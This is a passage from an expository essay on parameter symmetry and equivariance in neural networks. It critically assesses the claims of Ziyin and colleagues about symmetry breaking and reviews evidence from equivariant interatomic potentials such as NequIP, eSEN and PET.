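Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make much bolder claims in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*. They use "symmetry breaking" as physicists do. A network is in a symmetric state if the symmetry leaves its weights unchanged, as swapping two identical units does. The network breaks this symmetry when the two units become different and restores it when they become identical again.

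They propose that these changes largely determine three things about neural networks. Learning should advance in jumps between states with different symmetries. A trained network should end up with an amount of symmetry that suits the complexity of its task. And networks should need parameter symmetry to form abstract internal representations, such as one that is nearly the same for every picture of a cat. Unlike scale invariance, these hypotheses don't follow algebraically from any architecture.

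The hypotheses also don't cover every parameter symmetry. Scale invariance has no useful symmetric state, because doubling any nonzero weights changes them. Ziyin and colleagues list its symmetric state as "none". The hypotheses therefore barely apply to the symmetry behind Li and Arora's theorem.

### Sudden drops in the loss

The earlier network with two biases, f(x) = (x + a)² + (x + b)², shows how symmetry could produce a jump when the target is 2x² + 2. If a and b both start at 0.001, gradient flow keeps them equal and the loss never falls below 2. If they start at 0.001 and −0.001, the difference between them grows, slowly at first. The loss takes about 1.27 units of time to fall from 2 to 1.9, then only 0.61 to fall from 1.9 to 0.1. Starting a thousand times closer to zero lengthens the initial plateau to about 3 units, but the drop from 1.9 to 0.1 still takes 0.61.

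Ziyin and colleagues looked for this pattern in a network with five layers, 64 units per layer and tanh activation. They trained it on 300 examples to imitate another network of the same design. They started its weights close to zero, so that all its units were nearly identical, and measured the distances between 63 pairs of units in the first layer during training. The loss fell quickly around when pairs moved apart by more than a chosen threshold, and levelled off when no pairs did. They found similar patterns in networks whose activation functions were squares or sines.

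The timing fits the hypothesis, but it does not show that symmetry breaking causes the drops. A network whose units are all alike can compute very little, so its units must become different as it learns a complicated function, whatever causes the learning to speed up. Starting the weights near zero also makes the gradients small, which could produce a plateau by itself. An experiment could separate these effects by starting the units closer together while keeping the weights the same size. If near-identical units cause the plateaus, the plateaus should get longer.

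### Vision transformers of two sizes

The complexity hypothesis is meant to explain why very large networks often generalize as well as smaller ones. A wide layer with many identical units has only the capacity of a narrower one, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that a network that starts in any symmetric state trains exactly as some smaller network would. Weight decay and the randomness of small batches can both push units towards such states. Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that, with a fixed amount of regularization (anything that favours simpler solutions, such as weight decay), units closer than a certain distance merge. A layer could then hold only a limited number of different units, however wide it is. They prove this only in a special case.

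Some of their experiments with artificial data support the idea. In both a small ordinary network and a small transformer, more units became nearly identical when the labels were noisier or the target function was simpler. In another, a network had to reproduce its input of 300 random numbers. With weight decay or small random batches, the number of independent directions in its hidden layer stopped growing once the network was wide enough.

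The vision transformers ViT-Base and ViT-Large were both trained on ImageNet, but ViT-Base has about 80 million weights and ViT-Large has about 300 million. Their attention layers had similar amounts of symmetry, as the hypothesis predicts for networks that learn the same task.

The way symmetry was measured weakens this comparison. The query and key weights are defined as being in a symmetric state when both matrices have zero strength in the same direction. But the measurement counts any direction in which the two matrices have nearly equal strength, even if both are strong. Weight decay by itself tends to equalize the strengths, as it did for u and v in the two-weight network. The similarity between ViT-Base and ViT-Large might therefore reflect weight decay more than the complexity of the task.

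### Neural collapse and shared representations

Late in training, image classifiers often represent all pictures of one class in nearly the same way just before the output layer, a pattern called neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, one ordinary and one with its symmetries removed, and compared how they represented ten pictures from each class. The differences within each class almost vanished in the ordinary network but remained clearly visible in the other.

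Of all their evidence, this comes closest to showing what would have happened without the symmetry, but it doesn't show that neural collapse needs permutation symmetry. They removed the symmetry by adding fixed random values to the network, which may have had other effects too. Lim and colleagues' fixed weights had the same problem. The altered network also kept part of the pattern. Its representations still varied mainly in a few directions, although the separation between the classes and the variation within them was less sharp.

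Ziyin and colleagues also proved a theorem about representations in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. The theorem covers two such networks with different widths and depths, each trained on a differently transformed version of the same data. If both reach the lowest possible loss, then under certain assumptions about training noise, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale. They illustrated this with two six-layer networks trained on transformed MNIST digits.

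The trained networks have matching layers because of noise in training as well as symmetry, so the paper is wrong to attribute the result to "symmetry alone". The symmetry provides infinitely many sets of weights that compute the same function, and most of these do not have matching layers. Only the noise makes the networks settle on ones that do.

Ziyin and colleagues discuss this problem among the alternatives to their view. They accept that most of their examples combine symmetry with noise or weight decay, and that symmetry may not be necessary, since neural collapse could happen in several ways. The second concession is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that abstract representations require symmetry. It matters less to engineers, who need only one way to produce neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues also raise the possibility that something more general than symmetry, such as topology,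 accounts for the same phenomena.

A retitled version, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*, presents the idea as a direction for research. A summary from a research institute that supported part of the work calls the evidence suggestive but not yet definitive.

### A universal explanation from architecture

Ziyin and colleagues want an explanation that does not depend on details such as small differences in architecture, the loss function or the training technique, because the phenomena they discuss appear in many kinds of network. Parameter symmetries seem a poor choice for this, because Ziyin and colleagues themselves list each symmetry with particular designs, such as rescaling with ReLU units and sign flips with tanh units.

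They could reply that nearly all architectures have permutation symmetry. It remains when the activation function changes, and it also applies to attention heads and to the experts in a mixture-of-experts network. A feature all these networks share could explain a phenomenon they all show. The reply is reasonable, but it has three difficulties.

Networks have permutation symmetry whether or not they show a long plateau. The network with two biases has a long plateau if it starts at (0.001, −0.001) and none if it starts at (0.5, −0.5), although its symmetry is the same in both cases. Similarly, Ziyin and colleagues started their tanh network near zero to put it close to a symmetric state. The symmetry might be necessary for the plateau, but the starting weights determine whether one occurs.

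The exact symmetry may also be the wrong property to base predictions on. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, the relevant property was whether units were interchangeable on real data, which depends on more than the architecture.

Finally, these networks have other features in common, and some of those can produce sudden learning without any parameter symmetry. Consider a network with three layers of one unit each, no activation function, and a single weight w that all three layers share:

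f(x) = w·w·w·x = w³·x

Different values of w always give different functions, so this network has no parameter symmetry. Suppose the target is 6x, the loss is ½(w³ − 6)², and training starts at w = 0.1. Under gradient flow, the loss takes nearly half a unit of time to fall by a tenth, then loses another 80 per cent of its initial value in about 0.06 units. The plateau occurs because each layer's effect is multiplied by the weights of the other two, which makes the slope of the loss, 3w²(w³ − 6), small when w is small.

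Ziyin and colleagues claim that symmetry is the main cause of such jumps, not the only one. Most networks don't share one weight between all their layers, but nearly every deep network multiplies the effects of its layers, so this multiplication is as universal as permutation symmetry. To support their hypothesis, they would need to show that removing the symmetry from a deep network also removes its plateaus.

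### The place of symmetry in a theory of deep learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give a different account of how deep learning might get a unified theory. (The first author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon.) They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as deep linear networks.
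2. Networks often become easier to describe in the limit of infinite width or depth.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. The loss, for instance, falls predictably as models, datasets and computing power grow.
4. Researchers can work out separately what settings such as the learning rate do.
5. Different networks trained on different data show some of the same behaviour.

They pair each with a counterpart in physics, such as the hydrogen atom for solvable cases and Kepler's laws for simple regularities. Symmetry isn't on the list, although the theory is modelled on mechanics and the second author, Daniel Kunin, also led the work on conserved quantities in *Neural Mechanics*.

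Symmetry appears under the third heading, where it explains those conserved quantities. Researchers first noticed the quantities in linear networks, where they seemed to be a curiosity. Others later traced them to continuous symmetries, which made it possible to derive similar quantities for other kinds of network. Simon and colleagues list the rotation symmetry between queries and keys as a source of conserved quantities, but Nguyen and Montúfar's results imply that the rotations themselves produce none.

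Simon and colleagues also discuss several phenomena that Ziyin and colleagues attribute to symmetry, but mostly explain them in other ways. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

| Phenomenon | Explanation from symmetry | Explanation in learning mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in sudden steps | Jumps between states with different symmetries | In deep linear networks, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first |
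| Neural collapse | Permutation symmetry together with regularization | The arrangement that minimizes the usual classification loss with a little weight decay |
| Good generalization in very large networks | Many units become identical | A preference for simple functions, which nobody has yet defined precisely in general |
| Similar representations in different networks | Symmetry gives training many equivalent solutions to choose from | The effects of noisy training in linear networks, and perhaps the structure of data more widely |

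The explanations in the two columns do not always conflict. For similar representations in deep linear networks, both refer to the same line of work, but one emphasizes the set of equivalent solutions and the other how training selects among them. The difference matters more for neural collapse. If the loss and weight decay are enough to explain it, a network without permutation symmetry should also show it. But ResNet18 without its symmetries showed it much less clearly, which favours Ziyin and colleagues unless their method of removing the symmetries also changed the effect of weight decay.

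Simon and colleagues want a theory to make quantitative predictions that measurements can contradict. The equations for conserved quantities and Kosson and colleagues' predictions about relative updates meet this standard. The three hypotheses about symmetry breaking don't yet meet it, because they include no general rule for when a symmetry will break or how many units will remain different.

Symmetry might play a smaller part in learning mechanics than in physics. Physicists used symmetries to narrow down laws they did not yet know, as Gell-Mann did with the strong force. In deep learning, Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Engineers write the architecture and the training rule themselves, and can record every weight at every step. They don't need a symmetry to discover the equations of training, but it can help them find quantities, such as η/‖w‖²,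 that make those equations easier to understand.

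## Network symmetries copied from the world

Engineers sometimes give a network a symmetry because what it models has that symmetry. For example, a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces, so an engineer can design a network that predicts the same energy for it in every orientation. The engineer still chooses the network's symmetry, but does so to match a natural one.

### Equivariance

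A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. The simplest example is a one-dimensional convolution, a layer that applies the same few weights at every position in a list. Suppose that each output is the input at that position minus the input just before it:

y_i = x_i − x_(i−1)

The layer turns (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0). If we shift the input one place to the right, to (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0), the output becomes (0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0), which is the old output shifted one place to the right. Apart from complications at the ends of the list, this works for every input. If f is the network and g the transformation, then

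f(g·x) = g·f(x)

When the output should stay the same, as a molecule's energy does, the right side is just f(x), and the network is invariant.

Equivariance describes how a network's output changes with its input, so we check the convolution for it by keeping the weights fixed and comparing the outputs for two inputs. Parameter symmetry involves changes to the weights themselves. Training can also make an ordinary network nearly equivariant, but it cannot give the network a new parameter symmetry, because parameter symmetries depend only on the architecture.

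### Forces on a turned molecule

To simulate a molecule, chemists calculate the force on each atom, move the atoms slightly, and repeat. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take a lot of computation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate their results.

Suppose a two-atom molecule lies along an east–west line and is slightly stretched. The forces pulling its atoms together point east and west. If the molecule turns to lie north–south, the forces must turn with it. Otherwise, they would set the molecule spinning, which would violate conservation of angular momentum.

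The same conclusion follows for any molecule from the fact that rotation leaves its energy unchanged. Let r stand for the positions of the atoms and R for a rotation, so that E(R·r) = E(r). The forces F are minus the slope of the energy, and differentiating both sides with respect to r gives

F(R·r) = R·F(r)

A network that predicts an invariant energy and calculates the forces from its slope therefore gets forces that turn correctly.

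One way to make the energy invariant is to give the network only the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change. NequIP, a network that Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022) introduced in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*, also uses directions. It describes the position of each neighbouring atom by a distance r_ij and an arrow d_ij of length 1. The learned weights act only on the distance. In simplified form, an atom can then have the feature

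v_i = Σ_j w(r_ij)·d_ij

where w is a learned function and the sum runs over the neighbours. Turning the molecule leaves every w(r_ij) unchanged and turns every arrow, so v_i turns with the molecule. Later layers combine these features only in ways that preserve this property. For instance, the dot product of two arrows is a number that rotation doesn't change. NequIP can also use features of higher order, which capture more complicated angular patterns.

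### Training with less data

Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of liquid water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. When NequIP's training put most of the emphasis on forces, its force error for liquid water was 11.6 meV/Å, compared with 40.4 for DeepMD, and it also predicted forces better for all three kinds of ice. DeepMD predicted energies better, with errors of 1.0 meV per molecule for liquid water and 0.8 for one kind of ice, compared with 1.7 and 12.7 for NequIP.

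Batzner and colleagues tested whether equivariance was responsible for NequIP's efficiency by removing all the features that have a direction. For aspirin, this raised the force error from 8.2 to 42.2 meV/Å. On water, the full network also improved faster with more data. But the reduced network uses only distances, so its energy is also invariant and its forces also rotate with the atoms. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of passing directions between layers, but doesn't measure the benefit of the symmetry itself.

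A better test compares an equivariant network with one that lacks the symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The networks received a scene at two moments and had to predict the next. One was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer built to be equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts. For the same amount of computation, the equivariant network had the lower error, and its advantage grew substantially as the training set shrank.

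### A match between two symmetries

An ordinary network can give a molecule different energies in different orientations, and training has to eliminate these differences. An equivariant network is built to give the same energy in every orientation, so fitting it to an example in one orientation also fits it to that example in all the others.

Restricting a network to functions with a certain symmetry helps only if the correct function has that symmetry. An engineer could design a network whose predicted energy stays the same when a molecule doubles in size. This symmetry would be just as exact as rotational symmetry, but the network would be useless because stretching a molecule's bonds changes its energy. An equivariant network's success therefore depends on whether the symmetry its designer chose is one that atoms have regardless of the design.

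The objection that a chosen symmetry merely restates the design fails here, because a design can't guarantee that the world has the same symmetry. If someone in 1956 had built a network with exact mirror symmetry to predict the decay of cobalt-60, the network could not have predicted that most electrons leave opposite to the nuclear spin. The quantities conserved during training don't depend on whether the world has the network's symmetry.

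This explanation also fits French and Saatsi's account, on which we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on. The network's accuracy depends on both its own symmetry and the symmetry of its subject. Engineers can change the network's symmetry by redesigning it. They can't change the laws that govern atoms, but they can apply the same design to a subject that lacks the symmetry.

### Gravity and imperfect symmetry

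The laws of mechanics have no preferred direction, but objects near the ground fall downward. As Brehmer and colleagues point out, their scenes of falling objects are symmetric under rotation only if the direction of gravity is an input to the network and rotates with everything else.

Suppose an engineer leaves the direction of gravity out of the input to a rotation-equivariant network. The network receives the positions of a plain ball at two moments a tenth of a second apart, both at the same height, and must predict its position a tenth of a second later. Rotating the scene around the line through the two positions leaves the input unchanged, so the prediction must also stay unchanged. The predicted position must therefore lie on the line, but a real ball would be 9.8 centimetres below it. More training data could not correct this error. An ordinary network could learn from the examples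 which way is down, and the equivariant network could predict correctly if it received the direction of gravity.

Other subjects have a symmetry only approximately. If the right outputs for a scene and its rotated copy are 10.0 and 10.2, an invariant network must give the same answer for both, so the best it can do is answer 10.1, with an error of 0.1 on each. The constraint may still help when there are few training examples, because other errors may be much larger, but with many examples the 0.1 may be most of the remaining error. Some designers therefore loosen the constraint, producing what are called relaxed networks. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, give imperfect symmetry as the motivation for these networks and say that they seem to perform slightly better than perfectly equivariant ones.

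### Learning the symmetry from data

Even when the system being modeled has an exact rotational symmetry, engineers don't have to build it into the network. They can instead use data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training examples, with the answers rotated to match.

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that they simplified the architecture by leaving out invariance and equivariance under rotations and shifts of the whole molecule, which it did not need. The part that predicts atomic positions works directly on coordinates and was trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes more accurately than its predecessor, which shows that a network can be very accurate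 without the built-in constraint. The comparison does not show that removing the constraint helped, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, augmentation removed the equivariant network's advantage on small datasets if training made thousands of passes through the data. Augmentation made no difference when training used each example only once. In that single-pass setting, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one for the same amount of computation, at budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. But these budgets count idealized operations, and the actual training times of two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten.

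Some symmetries are much harder for a network to learn than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a structure are needed to cover each symmetry, assuming that predictions can change noticeably over about 0.1 Å.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
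| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift in place, for a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |

A large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so it supplies some of the rotated copies. Nothing comparable makes the 30! orderings of 30 atoms manageable, and nearly all current networks of this kind have the reordering symmetry built in. Even the ordinary transformer that Brehmer and colleagues used had built-in symmetry under reordering of its inputs. "Unconstrained" usually means only that a network has no built-in rotational symmetry.

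Learning a symmetry also leaves small errors in it. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from random augmentation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. But removing the symmetry constraint may make training easier.

### Results at larger scale

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, argue that building in the symmetry becomes more important as networks grow. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and found that the loss fell as a power of the computation C:

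loss ∝ C^(−γ)

| Network | Built-in rotational symmetry | γ | Factor by which ten times the computation divides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | no | 0.142 | 1.4 |
| EGNN | yes | 0.173 | 1.5 |
| GemNet-OC | yes | 0.255 | 1.8 |
| eSEN | yes | 0.403 | 2.5 |

Adding a penalty for violating the symmetry did not improve the ordinary network's exponent, and it required six times as much computation. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew as computation increased.

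The exponents support a narrower conclusion than the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh draw. Three of the four networks have the symmetry, but EGNN and eSEN, which both have it, differ much more than EGNN and the ordinary network do, so symmetry alone can't explain the results. As in the experiment with NequIP, much of the benefit seems to come from how a network represents directions and groups of atoms. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar design and found no clear difference in the exponents (0.236 with the symmetry and 0.268 without it).

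The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple design because standard transformers were unstable in their tests. Bigi and colleagues had better results with PET, an unconstrained network that applies attention to the links between neighbouring atoms. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, a version with 730 million weights scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN (1 is perfect), and had a lower error on a measure of atomic vibrations (0.119 against 0.170). On seven molecular datasets, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same.

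They also averaged PET's predictions on the materials benchmark over a grid of rotations, which restores most of the missing symmetry. This significantly changed only one of the measures, the accuracy of the predicted atomic positions.

Exact equivariance requires a lot of computation for quantities with complicated angular patterns, so engineers usually leave out features above a certain order. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show how this can lose information. If an atom has six identical neighbours at equal distances (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), the arrows d_ij cancel and the feature v_i is zero. The features of orders two and three are also zero, but the order-four feature is not. A network that stops at order three cannot recover this information by multiplying its features of orders one to three,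 because they are all zero.

Abbott and colleagues tested an equivariant network, MACE, on slightly disordered gold crystals, which nearly have this kind of symmetry. For parts of the answer above the network's maximum order, its predictions on new structures were often no better than predicting zero. A version with all the necessary orders did generalize, so the missing orders caused the failure, not the symmetry. PET has no such limit, but it learns late and weakly those quantities that behave differently from ordinary vectors and tensors under inversion. Abbott and colleagues call it an open question whether engineers should build in the symmetry or let the network learn it.

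The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes mixed evidence. In some studies, networks that first rotate each atom's surroundings to a standard orientation improved faster with more data, but augmentation gave better accuracy when data were scarce. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

A network evidently doesn't need built-in rotational symmetry to be highly accurate, but this doesn't undermine the explanation that networks with that symmetry succeed because it matches the world's. Augmentation works for PET because the forces on a real molecule rotate with it. If they didn't, the rotated copies would have the wrong forces, and PET would learn to predict them. Augmentation and built-in symmetry both depend on the symmetry of the world, and building it into the architecture is one way to make a network share it.

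### Traps created by an exact constraint

A constraint can also make the right function harder to find without excluding it. Xie and Smidt show how this happens in a small network whose answer must stay the same when three of its inputs change places. Leaving out its other inputs and units, the network has three hidden units that compute

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₂x₃

θ₂x₁ + θ₁x₂ + θ₂x₃

θ₂x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁x₃

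It applies ReLU to each sum and adds the results. Swapping two inputs swaps two hidden units, so the total stays the same.

When θ₁ equals θ₂, the three units are identical. Xie and Smidt prove that permutation symmetry, which keeps identical units identical in an ordinary network, still affects the constrained one. If the two parameters are suitably scaled, gradient flow cannot cross the line θ₁ = θ₂, so the side where training starts determines which minimum it can reach.

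In an ordinary network, swapping two units gives an equivalent setting on the other side of such a line, so neither side is worse. This is not guaranteed in the constrained network, because exchanging θ₁ and θ₂ changes the first unit's weights from (θ₁, θ₂, θ₂) to (θ₂, θ₁, θ₁), and reordering the original three units cannot produce that change. One side can therefore contain the right answer while the other contains only a poor minimum.

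Xie and Smidt tested this by training such a network to imitate another of the same design, so that a loss of zero was possible. The network being trained succeeded from some starting values of θ₁ and θ₂ and got stuck from others. Without the special scaling, the boundary between successful and unsuccessful starting values remained, but it was curved.

They then took a network stuck at a poor minimum and removed the constraint, so that all its weights could change independently. The minimum became a saddle point, and training continued to a loss of zero. The network had to break the symmetry temporarily to reach the right function, which was itself symmetric. By the end it was equivariant again, with the same weights as the network it was imitating except that its hidden units were in a different order.

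Removing the constraint helps only sometimes, and Xie and Smidt don't yet know in general when. Their proofs cover networks in which the symmetry reorders the hidden units, and they do not see how to extend the approach to networks that combine features as NequIP does. In 2024, Stefanos Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues relaxed the constraint during training and restored it at the end. This improved several kinds of equivariant network, though often only slightly.

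An exact symmetry can also trap a simulation that uses a fully trained network. At high temperatures, titanium atoms form a cubic crystal, but calculations that leave out heat favour a hexagonal one. If chemists start such a calculation from a perfect cubic crystal, an equivariant network predicts zero force on every atom, so the crystal never changes. This prediction is correct, because the forces cancel in a perfect cubic crystal. Bigi and colleagues found that PET's small symmetry errors were enough to push the crystal into a different, locally stable structure. Chemists using an equivariant network can avoid the trap by moving the atoms slightly out of place before they start.
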